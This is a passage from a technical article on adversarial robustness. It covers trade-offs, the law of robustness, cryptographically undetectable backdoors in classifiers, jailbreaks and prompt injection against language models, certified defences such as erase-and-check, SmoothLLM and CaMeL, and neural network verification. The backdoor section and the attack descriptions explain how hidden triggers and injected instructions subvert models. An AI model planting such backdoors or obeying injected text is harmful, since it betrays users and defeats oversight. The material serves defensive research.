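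$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Suppose the strong feature is right on $p = 95\%$ of inputs and clean accuracy is 99%. The classifier errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of the 5% where the strong feature is wrong. The attacker can reverse the weak features on the other 95%, which makes each of these inputs look exactly like a member of the opposite class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier therefore still follows the weak features at least four times in five, and they now point to the wrong class. Its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

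A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% accuracy both with and without the attack. On this data, the theorem rules out combining 99% accuracy with high robustness, but it allows a certified classifier with 95% robust accuracy.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which introduced TRADES, gives a starker example. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between stripes whose width equals the attack radius. The perfect classifier has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean and robust error of 50%. The conflict arises because the chosen radius puts every point within reach of the other class, so the correct label changes inside the perturbation set. A human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some image benchmarks may have a mild form of this problem.

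People seem to be both accurate and robust on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* treats this as evidence that a robust classifier exists, and proposes that finding one may take too much computation. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models exploit fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human-like robustness could require giving up some clean accuracy. The 2024 record holder lost little clean accuracy, which suggests that the required loss may be small on CIFAR-10.

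### Smooth fitting takes a large model

A small Lipschitz constant, together with a large enough margin, would give a guarantee over a whole region. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, showed that a small model can't have one if it fits noisy data too closely. Their law needs these conditions:

- The model has $p$ parameters of moderate size, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.
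- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussians and spheres have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits its $n$ training examples more closely than the noise level.

Up to logarithms and a factor for the closeness of the fit, the Lipschitz constant is then at least

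$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Like the generalisation bound, the proof relies on counting models. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry the function is nearly constant, so it outputs at least one of the two labels on only about a fraction $e^{-d/L^2}$ of inputs. The chance that it fits all $n$ examples is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $N$ functions to choose from, a fit is likely only if $\ln N$, which is roughly $p$, reaches $nd/L^2$.

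Fitting $n$ examples of dimension $d$ takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 150 million if every colour value counts as a dimension, though real images probably vary in far fewer ways. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke guessed that a smooth fit would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called the comparison highly speculative.

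The law applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level, so a trainer can avoid it by stopping earlier, as Rice, Wong and Kolter's early stopping may do. The law also concerns the model's steepest slope anywhere, its Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A large Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't show that most inputs are vulnerable to small perturbations. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) addresses that question more directly by using the average distance to the boundary between classes instead of the Lipschitz constant. According to Peter, this distance is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt d)$ for a classifier that fits $n$ examples and comes from a finite family of about $e^p$ classifiers, with $p\ge n$.

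The law is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved a version for any bounded data, but it only requires the Lipschitz constant to be at least of order $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 that is $50{,}000^{1/3072}$, or about 1.004, which is too small to be a meaningful constraint. Bubeck and Sellke hope that isoperimetry holds for real images in some lower effective dimension, but they don't prove it.

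*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) extends the law, up to a logarithmic factor, to two-layer networks with weights of any size, but three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate it. Peter extended the law to data with weaker concentration, uneven mixtures, several outputs and examples that depend on one another. He also cites a case in which models of one type stay fragile at any size, so under the law's assumptions a large model is necessary for robustness but not always sufficient. The same lower bound applies to certified networks that fit their data this closely.

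### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing has a limit of its own when the trainer is dishonest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to hide a weakness in any classifier with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. For images, it could work like this:

1. The trainer adds a check to the classifier. It tests whether the lowest bits of certain colour values form a valid signature of the rest of the image.
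2. If they do, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it answers as before.
3. To fool the classifier, the trainer signs the image and writes the signature into those bits.

A 512-bit signature changes at most 512 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, each by 1/255, which is well within a radius of 8/255. Every input therefore has an adversarial example. But if one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient procedure without the key can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. If the original was perfectly robust, the altered one would score perfectly under every feasible attack even though its true robust accuracy was zero.

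An inspector who reads the network's weights might notice the signature check. For networks with one hidden layer of random features, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hid a backdoor only in the trainer's random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Assuming certain mathematical problems are hard, even an inspector with the full weights can't efficiently tell the result from an honestly trained network.

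They call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. If a training method allows an undetectable backdoor, no efficient procedure can certify its honestly trained networks, because a procedure that approved them and rejected the backdoored ones would detect the backdoor. Conversely, if an efficient verifier can prove that honestly trained networks are safe, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor that breaks the proven property.

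The second construction is still far from practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that its designers did not test it on any real architecture. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) strengthens the result in another respect, with a backdoor that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs. If that holds, honestly trained networks of the same type must nearly always contain similar weaknesses, because otherwise an exhaustive search for such weaknesses could distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones. The trainer's key would only make the weaknesses easy to find.

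Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a user can limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting it. If the user averages a classifier's outputs over points around the input, any alteration much smaller than the averaging distance barely changes the result, whatever the trainer has hidden. A larger distance protects against larger alterations but makes the answers less accurate, and a trainer who knows the distance can plant a backdoor that uses a larger alteration.

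## Do the same limits hold for language models?

Most of the results so far concern images, where a threat model can set an exact limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel. Language models' failures are often harder to define than a wrong class label. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

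### Adversarial training with text

The basic defence against jailbreaks is refusal training. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and fine-tune the model on the pairs. When they keep adding harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, the process resembles adversarial training, with people doing the inner maximisation by hand. They can try only a tiny fraction of the requests a user might type.

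Adversarial fine-tuning automates that search. GCG, a 2023 attack, uses the model's gradients to choose tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that make a harmful request succeed. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a model against token strings chosen this way.

Tokens are discrete, so PGD can't take small steps between them. Latent adversarial training avoids this by altering the model's internal activations instead of its text. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ for the rest of the network. The objective is then

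$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the desired response, for example a refusal. This is the same min-max problem as for images, and it now has a well-defined perturbation set. But nobody knows which texts, if any, produce activations inside that set. Even a proof covering the whole ball would leave open whether a rewording of the request lands outside it. The model may also learn to enlarge its activations, which makes a fixed $\varepsilon$ relatively smaller.

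StruQ, a method from 2024, applies the same idea to prompt injection. It separates the user's instruction from the data the model should process, and trains the model on examples where the data contains another instruction and the correct output ignores it. As with refusal training, the model learns from the injections that the trainers thought of or generated.

### Why text has no agreed perturbation set

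For images, a small ℓ∞ ball is a workable perturbation set because the right answer seldom changes inside it. The obvious counterpart for text, a limit on the number of edited words, works less well because a single edit can reverse the meaning. "Take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" differ by one word but need different answers. A complete rewording may change every word and keep the meaning, so a limit on edits can also exclude texts that need the same answer.

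A set of all texts with the same meaning would fit the problem better, but somebody has to decide which texts belong to it. If a second network decides, the guarantee depends on that network, which an attacker can also fool. Even a narrow set, such as all strings of 20 tokens, has about $10^{90}$ members when the vocabulary is 32,000 tokens.

Failure is also hard to define, because people may disagree about whether a long answer is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) avoid this problem in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* by studying models that only score texts, such as reward models and rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. An attack succeeds if, for example, it gets an irrelevant passage ranked first, so nobody has to judge the content of an answer.

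### Gains that stay with one kind of change

Tamber and colleagues trained such models against several kinds of attack and tested each model against all of them. The token-swap attack replaces tokens in an irrelevant passage, guided by gradients, and has up to 512 steps to move the passage to first place. The insertion attack adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises. For rerankers, the results were:

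| Training | Token swaps, success (%) | Average edits needed | Inserted sentence, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.9 | 62 | 21.1 |
| Token swaps | 88.3 | 178 | 21.8 |
| PGD on the token embeddings | 97.6 | 76 | 20.1 |
| Inserted content | 100 | 52 | 0.2 |
| Combined | 94.5 | 151 | 0.3 |

Training rerankers on token swaps almost tripled the number of edits an attacker needed but did nothing against inserted sentences. Training them on inserted content nearly eliminated that weakness but made token swaps slightly easier. Protection can carry over from one kind of attack to another, since reward models trained on inserted content also became harder to attack with token swaps. Combining the methods protected the rerankers against both kinds of attack without making them worse at their ordinary task. But the combination included training on each kind, so its success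 doesn't show how well it would protect against an attack left out of training.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They fine-tuned two versions of BERT, a small language model, to detect spam. They trained the first on only two kinds of alteration, inserted characters and invisible characters, and the second on every kind. On five other alterations of ordinary characters, such as deleting or swapping them, the first version was at most 2.3 percentage points behind.

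Some protection carried over to messages in which the spammer had replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Accuracy on them rose from 41.3% to 79.7%, which was still 19.8 points below the fully trained model's 99.5%. These messages look unchanged to a reader, but the model receives quite different tokens. Salman and colleagues generated the altered messages in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the retrained model might do better even with the familiar alterations.

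They also tried ensembles. Seven of their own detectors caught 85.0% of the look-alike messages when a minority of votes was enough to flag a message, but only 17.6% under a majority vote, because most of the seven failed on the same messages and outvoted the ones that worked. The minority rule also flags more legitimate messages, which is a serious problem when most messages are legitimate.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models that generate text, three of them based on training. None withstood adaptive attackers, who succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

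### Larger models

Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests that robust fitting needs a large model, but scale alone may not be enough. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) tested several families of models on classification tasks and found that larger models weren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models learned more from each attacked example but needed more computation for the same gain in robustness.

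They also compared how quickly attackers and defenders benefit from extra computation. In every model they studied, the attacker gained more from it than the defender did through adversarial training. The trends suggested that the defender might eventually gain the advantage in very large, adversarially trained models, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

Evidence from deployed systems is also mixed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents. Robustness had little correlation with a model's size, its capability or the amount of computation it spent on each answer. Earlier that year, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by an OpenAI team, reported that giving a model more time to reason often made attacks less successful, with some exceptions. The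 competition can't isolate the effect of extra reasoning in one model because it included models from many developers, who train them differently.

### Checking every shortened version of a prompt

A guarantee becomes possible once somebody fixes a perturbation set, even a narrow one. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues did this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), with a method called erase-and-check. Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens after a harmful request. The defence works as follows:

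1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
3. Refuse if the filter flags any of the 21 versions.

One of those versions is the original request without the added tokens. If the filter flags that request on its own, it will flag it here too, whatever the attacker added. The proof assumes only that the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, and nothing about the language model or the attack. Certified accuracy on harmful requests therefore equals the filter's accuracy on the same requests without added tokens, which was 92% in the paper's tests.

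The amount of computation depends on which changes the attacker may make. If the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere, the defence has to check every way of erasing them, which means about six million versions for a prompt of 60 tokens with up to five added. The filter also gets 21 or more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. The designers reported that it still handled 94% of safe prompts correctly, but Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, measured a larger loss on a different task. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly followed 63.2% of a set of ordinary instructions without erase-and-check and 47.2% with it.

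The theorem also doesn't cover rewording. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an automated attack that writes fluent prompts still succeeded on 40% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5-turbo behind erase-and-check. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the original request with a few tokens added.

### Voting over random edits

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts random-noise smoothing from image classifiers to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model refuses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack string stops working once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. That is plausible for the brittle strings GCG produces, but a fluent request usually still works with a few typing errors.

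Lin and colleagues' method adds a step that repairs each damaged copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model reads it. Their theorem covers any defence of this type. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the model refuses a single edited copy, and $N$ the number of copies. The vote produces a refusal with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}$$

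With ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. An exact binomial calculation shows that 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. For a target of 99.9%, the bound requires an $\alpha$ above 1, so it gives no guarantee with ten copies.

The larger problem is that $\alpha$ depends on the prompt, which the attacker chooses. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If the model refuses only 40% of the edited copies, a vote over ten copies results in refusal 37% of the time, and a vote over 100 copies about 3% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that voting makes refusal nearly certain when the model refuses most edited copies of a prompt, but it can't establish that the model will refuse most copies of a prompt nobody has seen.

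To fill this gap, Lin and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ rises with the share $q$ of the prompt that they alter, at a rate of at least $L$:

$$\alpha(q)\ge\alpha(0)+Lq$$

They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but that would give $\alpha(q)\le\alpha(0)+Lq$, an upper bound, when they need a lower bound. Nothing in the mathematics forces refusals to become more common as the edits increase. The measured results suggest that the required $\alpha$ is sometimes missing. An attack that could query the defended model and adapt its wording succeeded on 22% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, and 16% of requests to GPT-3.5-turbo, down from 98% and 56% without the defence. The defence therefore helps a great deal, but ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one.

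### A certificate that fails its own proof

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger result, which would hold for every way of replacing up to $r$ tokens in a prompt. Their method hides tokens instead of altering them. It makes copies of the prompt, each keeping $k$ of the $n$ tokens, chosen at random, and decides whether to refuse by a vote over the model's responses to the copies.

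If the attacker has replaced $r$ tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

$$\rho=\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Those copies are the same as before the attack, so the model's answers to them can't change. In the worst case, all the other copies switch sides. The refusing share falls by at most $1-\rho$ and the complying share rises by at most $1-\rho$, so the vote is safe if

$$p_{\text{refuse}}-p_{\text{comply}}\ >\ 2(1-\rho)$$

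Cheng and colleagues derive this in their proof, but their theorem gives the condition as $1-2\rho$, which is weaker by exactly 1. Their algorithm uses the weaker version.

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens in each copy. A single replaced token then appears in 70% of the copies, and if it changes the prediction on all of those, it decides the vote. The correct condition requires a gap of more than 1.4 between two vote shares that can differ by at most 1. The recommended setting therefore certifies no edits, although they report a median of eight.

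A valid certificate against even one replaced token requires keeping fewer than half of the tokens. Keeping 10% can certify up to six replacements if the model's answers are almost unanimous, far fewer than the reported median of 28. With 10% of the tokens, the model answered 34.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. With 90%, it answered 68.3% correctly.

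The proof also compares the two prompts position by position, so it covers only token replacements. Inserting one token near the start shifts every token after it, which counts as a change to nearly every position. These limits don't change the measured result at 70%, where GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

### The "Defense Trilemma" and its continuity assumption

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, argue that no guarantee of this general kind can be complete. They consider a wrapper, a function $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. A continuous score $f$ measures how unsafe the model's response to a prompt is, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. Their theorem states that no wrapper can have all of these properties when some prompts are safe, others are unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected:

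- it is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged;
- it makes every prompt safe.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x)=x$ and a threshold of $\tau=0.5$. The wrapper leaves prompts below the threshold unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. By continuity, it must also leave their limit, 0.5, unchanged, but 0.5 isn't below the threshold. A computer has checked the theorem's proof, so any doubt is about whether its assumptions fit language models.

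The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the wrapper is continuous. In the same example, a wrapper that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and sends everything else to 0 keeps all the safe prompts and removes all the unsafe ones. Bhatt and colleagues give this counterexample and exclude blocklists and classifiers from the theorem's scope. But filters that replace a suspicious prompt with a fixed harmless one are among the most common defences, and they are discontinuous in the same way.

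Real prompts are also separate strings with nothing in between, so the space of prompts isn't connected. Bhatt and colleagues respond, correctly, that any finite set of measured scores extends to a continuous function on a connected space, but the point where the wrapper must fail may then lie between prompts, so no user could type it. Their result for finite sets doesn't assume continuity, but it shows only that a complete wrapper must send two different prompts to the same output, which a wrapper does on purpose if it replaces every harmful prompt with one harmless prompt.

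In their experiment, they scored GPT-3.5-turbo's responses on a grid of 82 cells, each representing a kind of prompt, and 66 cells were unsafe. Rules for rewriting prompts left fewer unsafe cells when they could jump further across the grid, and those that could jump eight steps left none. They also built a smooth rule for which the theorem predicts failure. It moved each prompt in a direction that hardly reduced its score, and 68 cells were unsafe afterwards.

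The theorem does apply to a defence that adjusts a model's embeddings smoothly and must leave safe inputs unchanged. Even there, its basic form guarantees only that one input will sit exactly at the threshold, which is harmless if the threshold is strict. For ordinary filters, the obstacle is detecting unsafe prompts. The jumping wrapper works only if it can do this, which requires a classifier that no attacker can fool.

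### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

Developers and security agencies have been pessimistic about prompt injection for a more practical reason. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that these attacks may never be fully mitigated. SQL injection is an older attack that inserts commands into a database through a form field. Programmers can stop it by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model reads instructions and data as one stream of tokens. OpenAI wrote that month that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that no browser agent was immune and that even a success rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk.

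If the model can't be trusted to keep instructions and data apart, the software around it can do so. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, CaMeL. It could be used, for example, when a user asks an assistant to find an invoice in the inbox and forward it to the accountant.

1. A first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program with those two steps.
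2. A second model reads the emails and extracts the invoice. It can't use any tools.
3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action with consequences, such as sending an email, the interpreter checks a security policy and blocks the action or asks the user.

An email that contains an instruction to delete all files can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The email also can't cause the invoice to be sent to a recipient that the policy forbids. This guarantee follows from the interpreter and the policy, so it holds for every possible email, including ones that completely fool the second model, and doesn't require a perturbation set for text.

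CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and data flows, but not whether the content is true. A malicious email can still make the second model extract the wrong invoice or produce a false summary that misleads the user. Security also depends on the policy, which can be loose enough to permit a harmful action, or so strict that users receive too many approval requests and may stop reading them. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect against jailbreaks. It also works poorly when the right next step depends on a document's contents, as when a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email requests.

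On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with injected instructions, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. These are modest drawbacks for a guarantee that no amount of training on injected instructions has provided, though it covers only the actions that somebody wrote a policy for.

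## How does verification prove that no small change can alter a prediction?

A guarantee about a network's own answers has to come from the network's arithmetic, unlike CaMeL's guarantee, which comes from the software around a language model. A verifier uses that arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, no perturbation in the set can change the prediction.

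A network small enough to check by hand shows how the main methods work. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units that compute their sum and their difference. Each unit then applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sum gives the score of the correct class and the difference gives the score of the only other class, so the margin is

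$$m=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

At the input (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 1. An attacker may change each value by up to $\varepsilon$. (With ten classes there would be nine such margins, and a proof would need a positive bound on each.)

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method carries a lowest and a highest value for every number through the network. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ it runs like this:

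1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 and 0 to 0.2.
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This proves that the input is safe. The bound is slightly below the true minimum of 0.8, but any positive bound is enough.

For $\varepsilon=0.3$ the same steps give a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is too low to prove that the input is safe. It is safe, because the true minimum is 0.4. The interval method misses this because it bounds the sum and the difference separately, although both depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The sum is 0.4 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0.2, while the difference is 0.6 only if $x_1$ is 0.8, so no single input gives both values.

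### Linear relaxation

CROWN, the best-known method of linear relaxation, keeps the connection to the inputs by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that lie above or below it. Suppose the number entering a ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. The ReLU's graph then lies on or below the line that joins its two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b)\le\frac{u\,(b-l)}{u-l}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.3$ the difference lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the line is $0.5b+0.3$. The sum is always positive, and its ReLU needs no approximation. Putting both into the margin gives

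$$m\ \ge\ (x_1+x_2)-0.5(x_1-x_2)-0.3\ =\ 0.5x_1+1.5x_2-0.3$$

This is lowest when both inputs are 0.2, where it equals 0.1. Because the bound is positive, the linear relaxation proves safety, which intervals could not do.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the margin and works back layer by layer. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's output lowers the margin, and with its lower line if the output raises it. Any lower line $\alpha b$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, and a refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound as far as it can.

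### Branch and bound

At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the linear relaxation also fails, giving a bound of −0.2. The remaining error comes from the difference unit, which may be positive or negative, so the next step is to treat the two cases separately. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the margin is exactly $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$. If $x_1<x_2$, it is $x_1+x_2$. Both are at least 0.4 for $\varepsilon=0.3$ and at least 0.2 for $\varepsilon=0.4$, and these bounds are the true minima.

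The formulas matter as much as the split. With intervals alone, the case $x_1\ge x_2$ would still give −0.2 at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

| Method | Bound at ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.3 | At ε = 0.4 | Proves safety for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.33 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

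1. Compute a lower bound on the margin, usually with a linear relaxation. If it is positive, this case is safe.
2. If it is not, search for an input with a negative margin. If the search finds one, stop, because the property is false.
3. Otherwise pick an unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can have either sign, split the case in two, and start again with each half.

The proof is complete when every case has a positive bound. With $k$ unstable ReLUs there are at most $2^k$ cases, and the network is linear in each. Good bounds prove most cases long before every unstable ReLU has been split. β-CROWN refines this method by including conditions such as $x_1\ge x_2$ in the bounds, which lets a graphics processor (GPU) work on many cases at once.

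### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call a method sound if every property it establishes is true. All three methods above are sound, but a tool that treated a failed PGD search as a proof would not be. A method is complete if it can prove every property that is true. Intervals and linear relaxation are incomplete, so a bound of −0.2 leaves open whether the input is safe. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it has enough time, but under a time limit it can end with no answer.

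### Why exact answers can take exponential time

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the question is whether some assignment meets all of them. A network can represent it as follows:

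- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
- Each condition becomes a unit such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3)$. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails.
- Each variable also gets the quantity $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1.

Proving that no input makes all these quantities zero is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A fast, exact verifier that worked on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

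All known complete methods therefore take exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues say the computation needed for a network with $l$ layers of $w$ units is proportional to $lw^2$ for intervals, $lw^3$ for linear relaxation and $2^{lw}$ for branch and bound. For seven layers of 250 units, these expressions equal about 440,000, 110 million and $10^{527}$.

Approximation doesn't avoid the problem either. In the worked example, intervals prove safety out to half the true radius, but Li and colleagues cite a proof that no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the true radius on every network, unless all NP problems have fast solutions.

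The worst-case time for verification is a poor guide to how long it typically takes. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When Katz and colleagues first checked ten safety properties of these networks, some checks took days and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools now solve all 186 checks, and the best of them usually needs less than three seconds.

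### What the tools can prove now

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The tools run on rented machines that cost the same, and the time limits for one benchmark (a set of related tasks) usually total at most six hours.

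In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won the main track, which had 16 benchmarks. In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools, the main track grew to 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 92%. PyRAT, from a French research institute, came third with 79%.

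Almost a third of the tasks concern one set of very small networks that classify sentences, so the overall share hides large differences. These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per task | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
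| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained for provability | – | 6 min on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though in some of them the attacker may change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and the radius is only 1/255, yet 77 of 200 tasks remain open. This set is hard on purpose, since it excludes images that PGD could break and images that a simple linear relaxation could prove.

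The last row comes from six networks trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. Those timeouts alone would take one machine about 35 days.

The unsolved images can even make it unclear which network is more robust. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, one of these networks has a certified accuracy of 66.0% and leaves 6.6% of images unsolved, so its true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version has a certified accuracy of only 60.3% but leaves 14.3% of images unsolved, so its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6% and could be higher than the first network's.

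### Why most networks resist proof

In the worked example, the linear relaxation is loose only because of the one unstable ReLU. The relaxation's upper line for this ReLU is too high by as much as 0.3 at $\varepsilon=0.3$, which is the gap between the bound of 0.1 and the true minimum of 0.4. A large network may have many thousands of unstable ReLUs, and each adds its own gap. Loose bounds in one layer also widen the ranges in the next layer, so more of its ReLUs appear unstable.

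Interval bounds loosen very quickly with depth. For example, a layer might replace two numbers with their sum and their difference, both divided by $\sqrt2$. Applying this layer twice returns the original numbers, so ten layers leave the input, and any change to it, as it was. But interval bounds widen by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in every layer, so after ten layers they are 32 times too wide. Linear relaxation gives exact bounds here because the example contains no ReLUs, but ReLUs between the layers would bring back part of the error.

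Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but does not keep ReLUs stable or bounds tight. Li and colleagues report that verifiers applied to such networks either run for a very long time or return useless bounds. Many of these networks are also not robust, so no verifier could prove that they are.

Adversarial training makes a network steadier, but it works only on the altered images an attack finds, so it doesn't keep the bounds tight either. The vision transformers in the table are an example, since their developers trained them mainly with PGD.

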